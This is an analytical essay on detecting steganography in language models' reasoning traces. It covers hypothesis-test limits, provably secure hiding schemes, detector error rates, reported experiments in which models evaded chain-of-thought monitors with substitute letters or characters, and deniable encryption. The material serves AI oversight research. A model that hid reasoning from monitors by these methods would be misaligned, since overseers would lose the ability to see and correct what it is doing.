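# Proving that a model's reasoning trace hides encoded content rather than noise

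## What an auditor would have to prove

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Developers and outside evaluators read traces to see what a model is doing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), looking for misbehaviour in traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. This works only if the text means what it seems to mean. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. An auditor who suspects it in a trace will find it hard to prove, because the better the message is hidden, the more the trace resembles any other text.

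A reasoning trace can look ordinary and still carry encoded content. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) encoded the digits 1, 0, 2 in the start of a schoolbook answer, "The train covers 120 km in 2 hours", by putting two spaces after "The", one after "train" and three after "covers". They also wrote the same digits as "overshadow disclaim marinade", using words taken from the traces of OpenAI's model o3. o3 itself has produced passages such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", which 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, finds hard to regard as thought at all. Most people would investigate that passage and accept the train sentence. The words it shares with the researchers' code don't show whether o3 was encoding anything when it used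 them.

### Where a message could hide

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability it assigns to every possible next token given the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each token. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that a longer computation therefore has to pass through the text, with the model writing down intermediate results and reading them back. So a reasoning trace can be working memory as well as commentary. Sampling alone also makes the trace vary from run to run, and a message could be hidden in that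 variation.

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, formulated the standard statement of the problem in 1983, and the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson retells it in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted. Encryption would hide the plan but reveal that they were exchanging secret messages, so they need to hide the plan (the payload) in an innocent-looking letter (the cover). Bob recovers the plan with a secret they share (the key). Anderson assumes that Willy knows the method but not the key.

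Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considered a practical problem with sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union would place in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. The host country wanted to be sure that a sensor sent only the agreed data, and Simmons showed how its check could fail. Suppose the sensor's owner has two secret encryption keys, and the output of either one decrypts to the same message. The owner uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the transmission, finds the message it expected and correctly concludes that the message conceals nothing. The extra bit is in the owner's choice between two transmissions that the host treats as equivalent.

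Prose offers such choices everywhere. In Anderson's version, Alice uses a keyed formula to compute one bit from each sentence of her letter, and she rewrites the sentence if the bit isn't the one she wants to send, which happens about half the time. Willy has no suspicious vocabulary to find, so he can only compare her letters with the cover distribution, which is how probable each text is in ordinary writing that carries no payload. His estimate of that distribution may be worse than hers.

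In a reasoning trace, the same model can be both sender and recipient, writing a message at one point in the text and reading it later. The key may be nothing more than the model's learned weights, so there doesn't have to be a codebook. The auditor is also worse off than Willy because he may not know the method and has to convince other people, whereas Willy could act on a hunch.

### Names that change from paper to paper

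Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel distinguish three behaviours. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has, such as digits from its prompt, in innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works out steps in a form that people cannot read, without trying to make the text look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, it works out steps inside text that appears to be about something else. Steganographic reasoning would damage oversight the most, because a model could carry out a long forbidden calculation without the overseer noticing. As of September 2026, they knew of no case in a production model.

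Other researchers use the same terms for different things. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, use "encoded reasoning" for steps that a model hides steganographically. Schulz, writing alone in 2025, used it more broadly, to include private dialects and ideas too alien for people to follow. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought …*, call a trace steganographic if a given monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the trace is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses its specific wording to reach the answer. Under that definition, a trace full of bare letters counts as steganographic if the monitor searches only for certain forbidden words. Schulz and colleagues class the same trace as encoded reasoning, since nobody would mistake it for a text about something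 else. A headline that a model "learned steganography" may therefore mean only that the model reasons in wording its monitor does not search for.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

An auditor who says that a trace hides something might be claiming that a payload exists, that it has a particular meaning, or that the model uses it. One of Skaf and colleagues' experiments helps distinguish these claims. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to track a coin through a series of flips, and penalised it for writing "Heads" or "Tails" in its trace. In successful runs, the model wrote R and L instead.

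Here the letters track the state of the coin, so they are clearly a code. Nothing about the letter R connects it to heads, and in other training runs the model settled on S and D, or on P and D, so a key from one run would be useless for the next. To test whether the model used the code, Skaf and colleagues forced the trace to begin with a fixed letter, whatever the state of the coin. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with a forced R and 55% with a forced L, but stayed at 98% when they forced the same opening without a letter. A fixed letter is right about half the time, so this is roughly the accuracy we would expect from a model that relies on the letter.

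Showing what a payload means and showing that it has an effect are separate tasks, and an auditor can succeed at one without the other. In several experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models that had to compute and hide a running series of values encoded the first few correctly and the rest no better than chance. The researchers think the models had worked out the early values internally and merely recorded them. On that reading, the payload existed and its meaning was known, but the models didn't use it to compute the values. In the reverse case, described by Anderson, a wartime postal censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The censor now had good reason to think the exact wording mattered to the recipient, but still didn't know what it meant.

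### What else could explain the text

Sampling alone produces variation that looks like capacity for a code. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay observed that a model which can describe a plan as firm, robust, sound or any of five other near-synonyms can encode three bits in that choice. 1a3orn replied that those words already differ in meaning, so a model has reason to choose among them without any code. Both points are fair, but the first shows only that a message would fit. Anderson argues that a suitable formula will extract random-looking bits from any text that could hold hidden bits, whether or not anyone put them there, so an auditor who extracts such a string has not yet shown that the trace hides a message.

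Odd wording can also be a leftover from training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did on the attempts that earned a reward, including accidents. If a model accidentally repeats a word on its way to a correct answer, training makes the repetition a little more likely, along with the good reasoning. 1a3orn calls these leftovers spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products with no function, and compares them to an athlete's lucky red socks. If the odd words are spandrels, deleting them should have little or no effect on the model's performance, but if they are the vocabulary of a working private language, deleting them should reduce it a great deal.

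A loss of accuracy after deleting the words still would not prove that they held content. Each additional token lets the model do more computation, even if the token is meaningless filler, and Schulz warns against confusing this benefit with information stored in the words. 1a3orn suggests that a burst of nonsense might also help a model stop repeating itself.

Roger and Greenblatt controlled for the extra computation a model gets by writing more text before it answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched a user's views, which the model had to infer from the user's birth year and opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. The model could not do this well without an intermediate step, so they assigned a bland opening sentence to each of 18 possible election years. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter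 at hand" stood for 1972. Models that learned to open with the matching sentence outperformed models that answered directly, although models failed to learn the code in two of six training runs. Models that opened with one of the 18 sentences at random could do just as much extra computation but did no better than those that answered directly, so the benefit came from which sentence the model wrote.

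Finally, the reader may be too weak to follow the reasoning. A layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics will recognise many of the words without following the argument, even though its author has hidden nothing. Schulz expects that very capable models might reason in this way. An automated reader can also miss a simple substitution. When Skaf and colleagues penalised around 70 ways of writing multiplication in an arithmetic task, the model switched to a Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk. Their string search missed it, but a person would have read it without noticing a change.

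### How much a flag is worth

A test for payloads can flag a clean trace, which is a false positive, or fail to flag a trace that holds a payload, which is a miss. To interpret a flag, the auditor needs both error rates, because together they give the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a flag is if the trace holds a payload than if it doesn't. He multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, the odds of a payload he would have given before running the test, to get the odds after the flag.

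Suppose a test catches 95% of payloads and falsely flags 1% of clean traces, and one trace in 1,000 holds a payload. Among 100,000 traces, the test flags 95 of the 100 that hold a payload and 999 of the 99,900 that are clean, so about 9% of the 1,094 flagged traces hold a payload. Equivalently, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 95 gives odds of 95 to 999. The test is useful, since a flag raises the probability of a payload almost ninetyfold, but an auditor who accused every flagged model would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

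A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability from 9% to about 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two monitors that both err because of the same odd phrase do not have independent errors. To reach 95% with a single test, starting from the probability before any testing, the auditor would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. Even if the test detected every case of encoded content, its false-positive rate would have to be roughly one in 19,000 or lower.

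The prior is harder to defend than the arithmetic. With a prior of one in 10, the same flag would imply a probability of 91%, and with a prior of one in 100,000, about 0.1%. Nobody can estimate the prior from past cases, because there is no confirmed case of steganographic reasoning in a production model.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the auditor counts as a clean trace. Schulz and colleagues asked a monitoring model, GPT-5-mini, to rate answers for anything that served no purpose in the task. At their threshold, it flagged 6% of plain answers and 6% of answers with digits hidden in the spacing. That gives a ratio of one, so a flag doesn't change the odds that an answer contains hidden digits. When answers began with code words such as "overshadow" and "marinade", the monitor flagged nearly all of them, for a ratio of about 17. But that ratio compares answers containing strange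 words with plain answers. If a model habitually used the same words in its traces, the monitor would flag clean traces too, and the ratio would fall towards one.

### What the auditor can get at

An auditor who has only the text can compute statistics on it and try decodings. One who can also rerun the model can sample many traces for the same question, or change part of a trace and see whether the answer changes, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin. But rerunning only shows how this model writes. If the model hides something every time, none of the samples is clean, and the auditor needs another source for the cover distribution.

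With access to the weights, the auditor can inspect the model's internal activity and train altered copies for comparison. Training records mainly help him estimate how likely encoding is before he examines a trace. If they show that a developer penalised certain words in traces while rewarding correct answers, the coin experiment gives him a reason to expect substitutes for those words, but not proof that any particular trace contains one.

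Outside evaluators often work with a mixture of these. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own evaluations, the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's assertions about matters such as training pressures. Such assertions can be wrong, and only the developer can correct them. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning traces of several models during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. It found no clear loss in how well overseers could monitor the traces, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

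## What statistical tests on the text can and cannot show

An auditor who has only the text can compare its probability as a clean trace with its probability as a trace holding a payload. The cryptographer Christian Cachin worked out a limit on how much this comparison can reveal. The limit applies to every test anyone could run on the text, from a word count to a careful human reading.

### Cachin's limit

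Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detecting a hidden message as a hypothesis test. The warden, Willy, must decide whether Alice wrote normally, so that her text comes from the cover distribution C, or hid a message, so that it comes from some other distribution S. Willy knows C exactly and can use any decision rule. His rule has a false-positive rate, α, and a miss rate, β.

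Cachin measures how far apart the two distributions are by their relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible text x. For each text, the logarithm measures how much more probable it is in ordinary writing than in writing with a message. The formula averages this over ordinary writing to give the relative entropy in bits. A scheme is ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε.

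Willy turns the text into a verdict, and no way of processing the text can separate the hypotheses better than the text itself does. So the relative entropy between his verdicts on clean texts and his verdicts on texts with messages cannot exceed ε either:

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

If Willy never accuses an innocent writer, α is zero and the inequality reduces to log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so his miss rate β is at least 2 to the power of −ε. When ε is 0.1 bits, he misses at least 93% of the messages. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, he can catch at most about 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. If one trace in 1,000 holds a payload, a flag from this test would raise the probability that a trace holds one to only about 1%. Catching 95% of payloads with the same false-positive rate requires a relative entropy of at least 4.2 bits.

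The bound limits how well any test can perform, and the best real test may do much worse. For example, a model might begin the last sentence of a clean trace with "So" 60% of the time and "Thus" 40% of the time. If it then starts hiding one random bit in each trace, writing "So" for 0 and "Thus" for 1, the two words become equally common. The relative entropy is 0.029 bits, so an auditor who allows no false positives must miss at least 98% of payloads. This auditor actually misses all of them, because both words also occur in clean traces and flagging either would produce false positives. Seeing "Thus" multiplies the odds of a payload by only 1.25, and seeing "So" multiplies them by 0.83.

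### When the two distributions match

Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions give every text the same probability. The likelihood ratio S(x)/C(x) is then 1 for every x. If the auditor put the odds of a payload at 1 to 999 before reading any traces, they stay at 1 to 999 however many he reads. He therefore cannot tell from the traces whether the model is hiding a payload. Wang and Moulin call schemes that meet this condition "perfectly secure" in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*.

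To escape statistical detection, traces with encoded content have to match the frequencies of ordinary traces across the whole collection. A model that repeats the same choice from trace to trace could get the frequencies right in any single trace and still leave a pattern across all of them.

Alice can match ordinary text almost perfectly without knowing any probabilities, as long as she can produce as many ordinary texts as she likes. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gave the first general proof of this, for a Willy with limited computing time. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues define security through a game. Willy receives texts from an unknown source, which either hides messages or produces ordinary text of the same length. He knows the hiding method, can sample ordinary text and picks the messages, but he doesn't know the key. The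 scheme is secure if no efficient procedure gives him more than a negligible advantage in telling the two sources apart.

Their simplest scheme resembles the one Anderson described, in which Alice rewrites a sentence if a keyed formula gives the wrong bit. Alice draws an ordinary text and sends it if the formula gives the bit she wants. Otherwise she draws a second text and sends that one, whatever its bit. The first draw is right half the time and the second corrects half the failures, so Bob reads the right bit about three times in four. Alice sends the same bit repeatedly and Bob takes the majority, which is right about 98% of the time with 15 copies.

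Redrawing does not detectably change the distribution of texts Alice sends. If the formula's outputs were truly random, she would keep her first draw with probability one half, whatever it was. A text that ordinarily occurs with probability p would then be sent with probability p/2 as a first draw and p/2 as a second, for a total of p. Real formulas are only pseudorandom, so their outputs look random to anyone who lacks both the key and enormous computing power. Hopper and colleagues prove that any efficient Willy who could detect the messages could also tell the formula from a truly random one.

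The proof assumes that good pseudorandom formulas exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. The proof also assumes that Alice can draw ordinary texts independently and go back for another draw from the same point. Hopper and colleagues regard this as the weakest part of their constructions, since a person asked to write a second, independent version of a sentence may not manage it, and a real warden would exploit that. A program that runs a language model can restore the text so far and sample again, but it may need a very large number of draws. Hopper and colleagues' more compact scheme searches for a text that encodes a whole block of bits at once, and a block of 20 bits takes about a million draws.

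### Exact matching with a known distribution

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, remove the need for redrawing when the sender knows the cover distribution exactly. The sender first combines the message with a secret key so that the resulting bits are uniformly random. She then links those bits to the words through a coupling, which is a joint table of probabilities whose row and column totals are fixed in advance. For the choice between "So" and "Thus", one such table is:

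| | "So" | "Thus" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Bit is 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

To send 0, the sender always writes "So". To send 1, she writes "Thus" four times in five and "So" otherwise. "So" appears 60% of the time and "Thus" 40%, as in clean traces. A recipient who reads "Thus" knows the bit is 1, and one who reads "So" can be five-sixths sure it is 0. Each word conveys 0.61 bits of the message on average.

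Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it works through a coupling. The proof is short because a coupling's column totals must equal the cover distribution, which is the same requirement as perfect security. Many couplings satisfy it, including a useless one in which the sender ignores the bit and writes "So" 60% of the time. The most efficient coupling has the lowest entropy, meaning it adds as little randomness as possible beyond what the message and the text already contain.

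Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of it and still match the totals exactly. The researchers' algorithm, iMEC, applies such an approximation token by token. After each token, the sender and recipient update their beliefs about the message in the same way, and the sender uses the next token to convey the part the recipient is least sure of.

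In experiments, iMEC hid random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2 (a language model), a speech model and an image model. Its relative entropy stayed within the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic in every setting, while two earlier methods, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, exceeded that level by many orders of magnitude. If the rounding error were 10⁻¹⁵ bits per token, an auditor would need a quadrillion tokens to accumulate one bit of relative entropy. iMEC's recipients misread fewer than one bit in a million. iMEC also hid up to 40% more than previous methods in the same amount of content, according to the University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*. However, its most efficient setting took about ten times as long as running GPT-2 itself.

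Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical tests may have little value within Cachin's model. They also point out that the model assumes Willy reads the letters without altering them, so it gives no protection against an auditor who rewrites a trace and watches what happens. They add that it assumes the sender knows the cover distribution, which is often unrealistic.

### When small differences add up

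That second assumption fails for photographs and recordings. Filler explains in a doctoral dissertation on hiding messages in digital images that nobody can estimate the distribution of real photographs accurately enough to match it, and that as of 2011 nobody had built a perfectly secure scheme for them. Text from a language model is an unusual cover because a computer can calculate the exact probability of every token. But a scheme benefits only if it uses those probabilities, and the crude "So" and "Thus" code doesn't use them.

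An auditor can catch the crude code by counting how often "So" appears. Relative entropy adds up across independent traces, so 0.029 bits per trace becomes 29 bits after 1,000 traces. In that many clean traces, "So" would appear about 600 times, give or take 15, compared with about 500 times, give or take 16, in traces with payloads. If the auditor sets the threshold at 550, both error rates are below 0.1%. To catch 95% of cases with a false-positive rate of 1%, he needs about 385 traces, though Cachin's bound shows only that he needs at least 145.

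These figures assume that every trace holds a payload, or that none does. If the model hid something in only 1% of its traces, the expected number of "So"s would shift by a hundredth as much. Since random variation grows only with the square root of the number of traces, the auditor would need 10,000 times as many, or about 10 million, for the same accuracy. He could use fewer if he knew which traces to pool, for example because he suspected the model of hiding its reasoning on one kind of task. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes the contest between a sender who spreads a message over many covers and a warden who pools the evidence. At the time, theorists had solved only a few special cases, and nobody knew a pooling method that worked well in general.

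The same reasoning gives a limit on how much an imperfect code can hide. Suppose a collection of traces contains 10,000 choices between "So" and "Thus", and the model uses some of them to encode its payload. In clean traces, the number of "So"s has a standard deviation of 49. Each choice the model uses lowers the expected number by 0.1, so it can use 490 choices before the shift reaches one standard deviation. With 40,000 choices, the standard deviation is 98 and the model can use 980. With four times as much text, it can hide only twice as much at the same risk. The share of choices it can use falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%.

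Suppose a sender hides content in m of the n places where a text could carry it. If m grows faster than the square root of n, an auditor can make his error rates as small as he likes by collecting enough text, and if m grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. Ker calls this the square root law and proves it for covers made of independent random bits. The square root appears because using m of n places changes the average distribution at each place in proportion to m/n. For small changes, relative entropy grows with the square of the change, so the total over n places is proportional to n × (m/n)², or m²/n, which stays constant only if m grows with the square root of n.

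*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before. A word in a reasoning trace can depend on something thousands of words earlier, so neither proof applies directly to traces. The law also assumes that the auditor doesn't know where to look. Ker shows that the sender can keep the hiding places secret only with a key that grows at least in proportion to the message.

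If the law does carry over, it helps the auditor in one respect, because a model that computes through hidden steps has to write down more of them as its problems get longer. If its code is imperfect, it would hide a roughly constant share of its text, and the evidence against it would grow with every trace. A perfect code removes this advantage, because the payload can grow in proportion to the text without adding any evidence.

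### Detectors trained on examples

The calculations so far require the auditor to know both distributions. In practice, he often trains a classifier to distinguish clean text from text with payloads, using examples of each. Researchers have proposed many such detectors. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures. They also note that the hiding methods have been moving from rules of thumb to provable security.

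Cachin's limit also applies to trained detectors, so they can do no better than guess against a perfectly secure method. But even a simple method can defeat a detector designed to find something else. In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, the monitor flagged answers with digits encoded in their spacing no more often than plain answers, although a few lines of code could have found the extra spaces.

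A detector learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples it was trained on. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of defences against hidden messages in model output, warns that detectors depend on the encodings they were trained on and lose accuracy on text from other sources. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, encoding method and kind of text used to measure it. The same study finds useful statistics in tools that tell machine writing from human writing, but notes that their task is different. An auditor of reasoning traces needs to tell apart two kinds of machine writing, a model's encoded output and its ordinary output.

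*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that missed encodings its designers had not expected. The researchers instructed three models to hide short messages in 7,200 answers, using rules such as "convert it to binary" or "spell it with the first letters of sentences". A program that was given each message then checked whether it could reconstruct that message from the answer. After examining the answers, the researchers added extraction procedures and found messages in 706 answers through patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. In 158 of these, the model had used word lengths as binary digits, with odd lengths for 1 and even lengths for 0. For example, eight words with 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the computer code for "s".

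Nearly all of the 706 answers came from one model, Gemini-3.5-Flash. Under the binary rule, it read back its own message in 331 of 400 cases, but the program's original checks had found no binary digits in any of those answers. Detection would have been harder for an auditor than for the program, because the auditor wouldn't know which message to look for.

As a control, Tailor and colleagues ran the added procedures on 1,500 answers paired with unrelated messages and found no matches. That is reassuring, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2% at 95% confidence. If only one trace in 1,000 holds a payload, a well-founded accusation requires a false-positive rate of about one in 19,000. To demonstrate that rate, an auditor would have to run the detector on about 57,000 clean traces without a false alarm.

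### Where the clean traces would come from

Nobody knows how to obtain 57,000 reasoning traces that are certainly clean. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the problem circular. An auditor needs the distribution of benign traces to identify which traces hide something, but must first identify those traces to define the distribution. A researcher who studies hidden messages in photographs can take her own pictures and know that they are clean, but an auditor has to collect traces from the model, and those may already hide something.

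Suppose the model with the crude code hides a bit in every trace. The auditor collects 1,000 of its traces as a reference and compares them with 1,000 suspicious ones. About half the traces in each set contain "So", so he finds no difference. Cachin's ε is zero for this comparison, though he could expose the code by counting "So" if he had a clean reference. If only half of the reference traces held payloads, he would see "So" in 55% of the reference traces and 50% of the suspicious ones. That gap is half what a clean reference would show, so he would need about four times as many traces to detect it.

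The auditor could take his reference from a different model, but models have different writing habits even when they hide nothing. If the other model wrote "So" and "Thus" equally often, a clean model that wrote "So" 60% of the time would fail the test, and more data would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Anwar and colleagues note that ordinary reasoning varies substantially between models and between training procedures, so a reference from one may not suit another.

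An earlier version of the same model looks like a more promising baseline, especially one from before any training that might have rewarded concealment. But training also changes a model's wording for other reasons, so the auditor has to tolerate some difference, and a payload can go undetected within that tolerance. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can encode large payloads while two standard measures of its text, relative entropy and perplexity, stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. Perplexity indicates how poorly a language model predicts a text. The study's experiments hid only one bit per token, so the claim about larger payloads rests on the proof alone.

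The same model's traces on harmless questions are no more reliable as a reference. Their wording differs because the subject differs, and a model that learned a code during training may use it on harmless questions too.

A developer could train a second copy of the model without the suspected pressure, for example without penalties on what it wrote in its traces. The auditor would then have good reason to presume that the copy's traces were clean, and he could measure how the penalties had changed the text. This is probably the best reference he can get. But a difference between the two sets of traces wouldn't show that the penalties had taught the model a code, because they might only have made it terser or given it a few meaningless habits. Cachin's Willy chooses between two stated hypotheses, whereas this auditor has one distribution that he presumes to be clean and no description of the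 alternative.

Asking a language model to judge whether a trace looks suspicious has the same problem, because the judgement depends on what the model treats as normal text. Anwar and colleagues argue that such judgements can miss hidden content that looks normal and flag odd text that is a harmless result of training. They propose comparing how much the trace helps readers who can decode it with how much it helps readers who can't, which requires no clean reference.

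### What a model would need

A cryptographer who hides messages in a language model's output uses a program outside the model. The program holds the key, reads the probability of every possible next token and chooses which one to write. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Bai, 2026) reports that provably secure schemes often need these explicit probabilities. It proposes a scheme that needs only an interface that accepts a seed, the number that determines the sampling program's random choices. A model writing its own trace normally chooses neither the seed nor the token. It computes the probabilities, and a separate program uses them to sample the token.

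The model can still change the probabilities. To follow the table for "So" and "Thus", it would give "Thus" a probability of 80% when the hidden bit was 1 and zero when it was 0. The average comes out right only if the model has an accurate estimate of how often it would have written "Thus" without a hidden message, which here is 40% of the time. It needs such an estimate for every choice it uses, and it has to work out the coupling within the limited computation available for each token. It also cannot use Hopper and colleagues' method of drawing again, because it cannot take back a token that the sampling program has drawn.

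The model would also have to scramble the payload, which would be harder still. The coupling preserves the cover distribution only if the hidden bits look random, and the intermediate results of a calculation do not look random to an auditor who knows the question. The model that Skaf and colleagues trained to track a coin wrote R for heads and L for tails. Even if a clean model had used the two letters equally often, an auditor could work out the coin's state and notice that the letters changed with it.

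A cryptographer avoids such patterns by combining each message with fresh key material. A model has the same weights on every run. If it also encoded the same intermediate result the same way each time, an auditor could ask one question 1,000 times and find "Thus" in about 80% of the traces, then ask a question with a different intermediate result and never find it. Hopper and colleagues describe how two people can avoid a related problem by deriving a fresh number from ordinary text they have already exchanged. In principle, a model could use the opening of its own trace for this, since sampling makes the opening different on each run. It would then have to compute a keyed pseudorandom function of that opening exactly, without writing down any steps.

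A model would need all of this only to escape an auditor who knows the cover distribution. If the auditor can only compare the trace with others from the same model, the crude code is enough to avoid detection, as long as the model always uses it.

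## Why a decoded message may still prove nothing

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a trace's statistics may still find a rule that turns the trace into a readable sentence. With enough freedom in choosing the rule, he could get a sentence out of any text, so the sentence may not prove that the trace contains a payload, even though it appears to show both that one exists and what it means.

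### One string, two messages

Suppose six sentences in a trace begin with "So", "The", "If", "We", "But" and "Now", and the auditor suspects that their first letters, STIWBN, are a message in a one-time pad. In this cipher, the key is a random string as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The recipient subtracts the key to recover the message. Here are two keys the auditor might try:

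| First letters | Key | Message |
|---|---|---|
| STIWBN | SAPWZD | ATTACK |
| STIWBN | PPDSOK | DEFEND |

In the fifth position, for example, the ciphertext letter is B (1) and one key has Z (25). Subtracting Z from B gives −24, and adding 26 to wrap around the alphabet gives 2, which is C. The other key has O (14) in that position, so the same steps give −13 and then 13, which is N.

There are 308,915,776 possible keys, and each turns STIWBN into a different string, so one key gives PLEASE and another gives BANANA. If the auditor thought ATTACK was nine times as likely as DEFEND before he saw the trace, he should still think so afterwards. He could have calculated the key SAPWZD by subtracting ATTACK from STIWBN, so getting ATTACK with that key is no evidence about the model.

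Decoding the trace to ATTACK would be strong evidence of a hidden message if the analyst had found the key somewhere else first, because a random key chosen without looking at the trace gives ATTACK only about once in 309 million tries.

### Keys made to be handed over

*Deniable Encryption* (Canetti, Dwork and colleagues, 1997) studies whether people could use this kind of ambiguity to protect a message under coercion. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and an eavesdropper, Eve, records it. Later Eve forces Alice to hand over the message, any secret key and the random numbers her program used to encrypt it. Eve can then repeat the encryption and check whether it produces what she recorded. With ordinary encryption, this check usually exposes a lie, because only one message fits. A deniable scheme includes a faking algorithm, which computes false random numbers that make the recording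 look like an encryption of some other message.

A sender-deniable scheme protects the message if Eve coerces Alice, and a receiver-deniable scheme protects it if she coerces Bob. A one-time pad is deniable, since Alice and Bob can claim to have used whatever key gives a harmless message. However, they must share a secret key that is as long in total as all the messages they will ever send. Canetti and colleagues wanted a scheme for people who have no shared secret.

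In one scheme, Bob publishes a method for making special strings that look random to everyone except him. To send one bit, Alice sends n strings, with an even number of special ones for 0 and an odd number for 1. If Eve coerces her, Alice claims that one of the special strings was random, which flips the bit. She cannot claim that a random string was special, because she could not show how she made it. Her lies therefore always lower the count of special strings, which gives Eve a slight statistical clue and a chance of at most 4/n of detecting the lie. To reduce that bound to one in a million, Alice would have to send four million strings per bit.

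Canetti and colleagues also describe an efficient scheme with a negligible risk of detection, but it requires Alice to claim that she used an ordinary encryption method when she actually used a special one. *Lower and Upper Bounds for Deniable Public-Key Encryption* (Bendlin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2011) points out that Eve may not believe her, and that the scheme doesn't protect Alice if Eve demands the random numbers for the special method.

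*On Minimal Assumptions for Sender-Deniable Public Key Encryption* credits Sahai and Waters with creating, in 2013, the first sender-deniable scheme without this weakness. Eve's advantage in telling real random numbers from fake ones is negligible, meaning it quickly becomes too small to matter as keys get longer. The scheme relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. In December 2021, Coladangelo noted in *Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World* that every fully efficient deniable public-key scheme then known relied on this technique.

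Bob cannot get the same protection if Alice simply encrypts a message with his public key and sends it. Bendlin and colleagues prove that if his secret key has σ bits, Eve can tell a fake key from a real one with an advantage of at least 1/(2(σ + 1)), which is about 0.2% for a 256-bit key. *Fully Deniable Interactive Encryption* (Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya, 2020) explains the attack behind this result. A fake key must contain, in some form, an instruction to decrypt one particular ciphertext falsely. Eve can run the faking algorithm on that key herself to add false instructions for other ciphertexts. A key of fixed length can hold only a limited number of instructions, so eventually the original one is lost and the key decrypts that ciphertext to the true message.

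Alice and Bob can avoid the limit by exchanging more messages. Bob sends Alice a random bit using a sender-deniable scheme. She then sends her own bit openly, flipped if Bob's bit was 1. Bob can later lie about his random bit and so about what he received. Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya built a three-message scheme that works even if Eve coerces both people and they tell her different stories. It also relies on obfuscation.

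A model is unlikely to run any of these schemes unaided, but they show that a key can pass every check against a ciphertext and still be false. If a developer explained a suspicious string by supplying a key that decrypts it to something harmless, the auditor would need a reason to believe the model used that key. Even an honest developer would have trouble providing that reason. The 1997 paper observes that because Alice can decrypt a message in many ways, she cannot convince Eve even when she tells the truth.

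None of these schemes protects Alice if Eve can read her computer's memory. An auditor who can read a model's weights and internal activity is closer to that position than one who has only the text and a proposed key.

### Evidence outside the container

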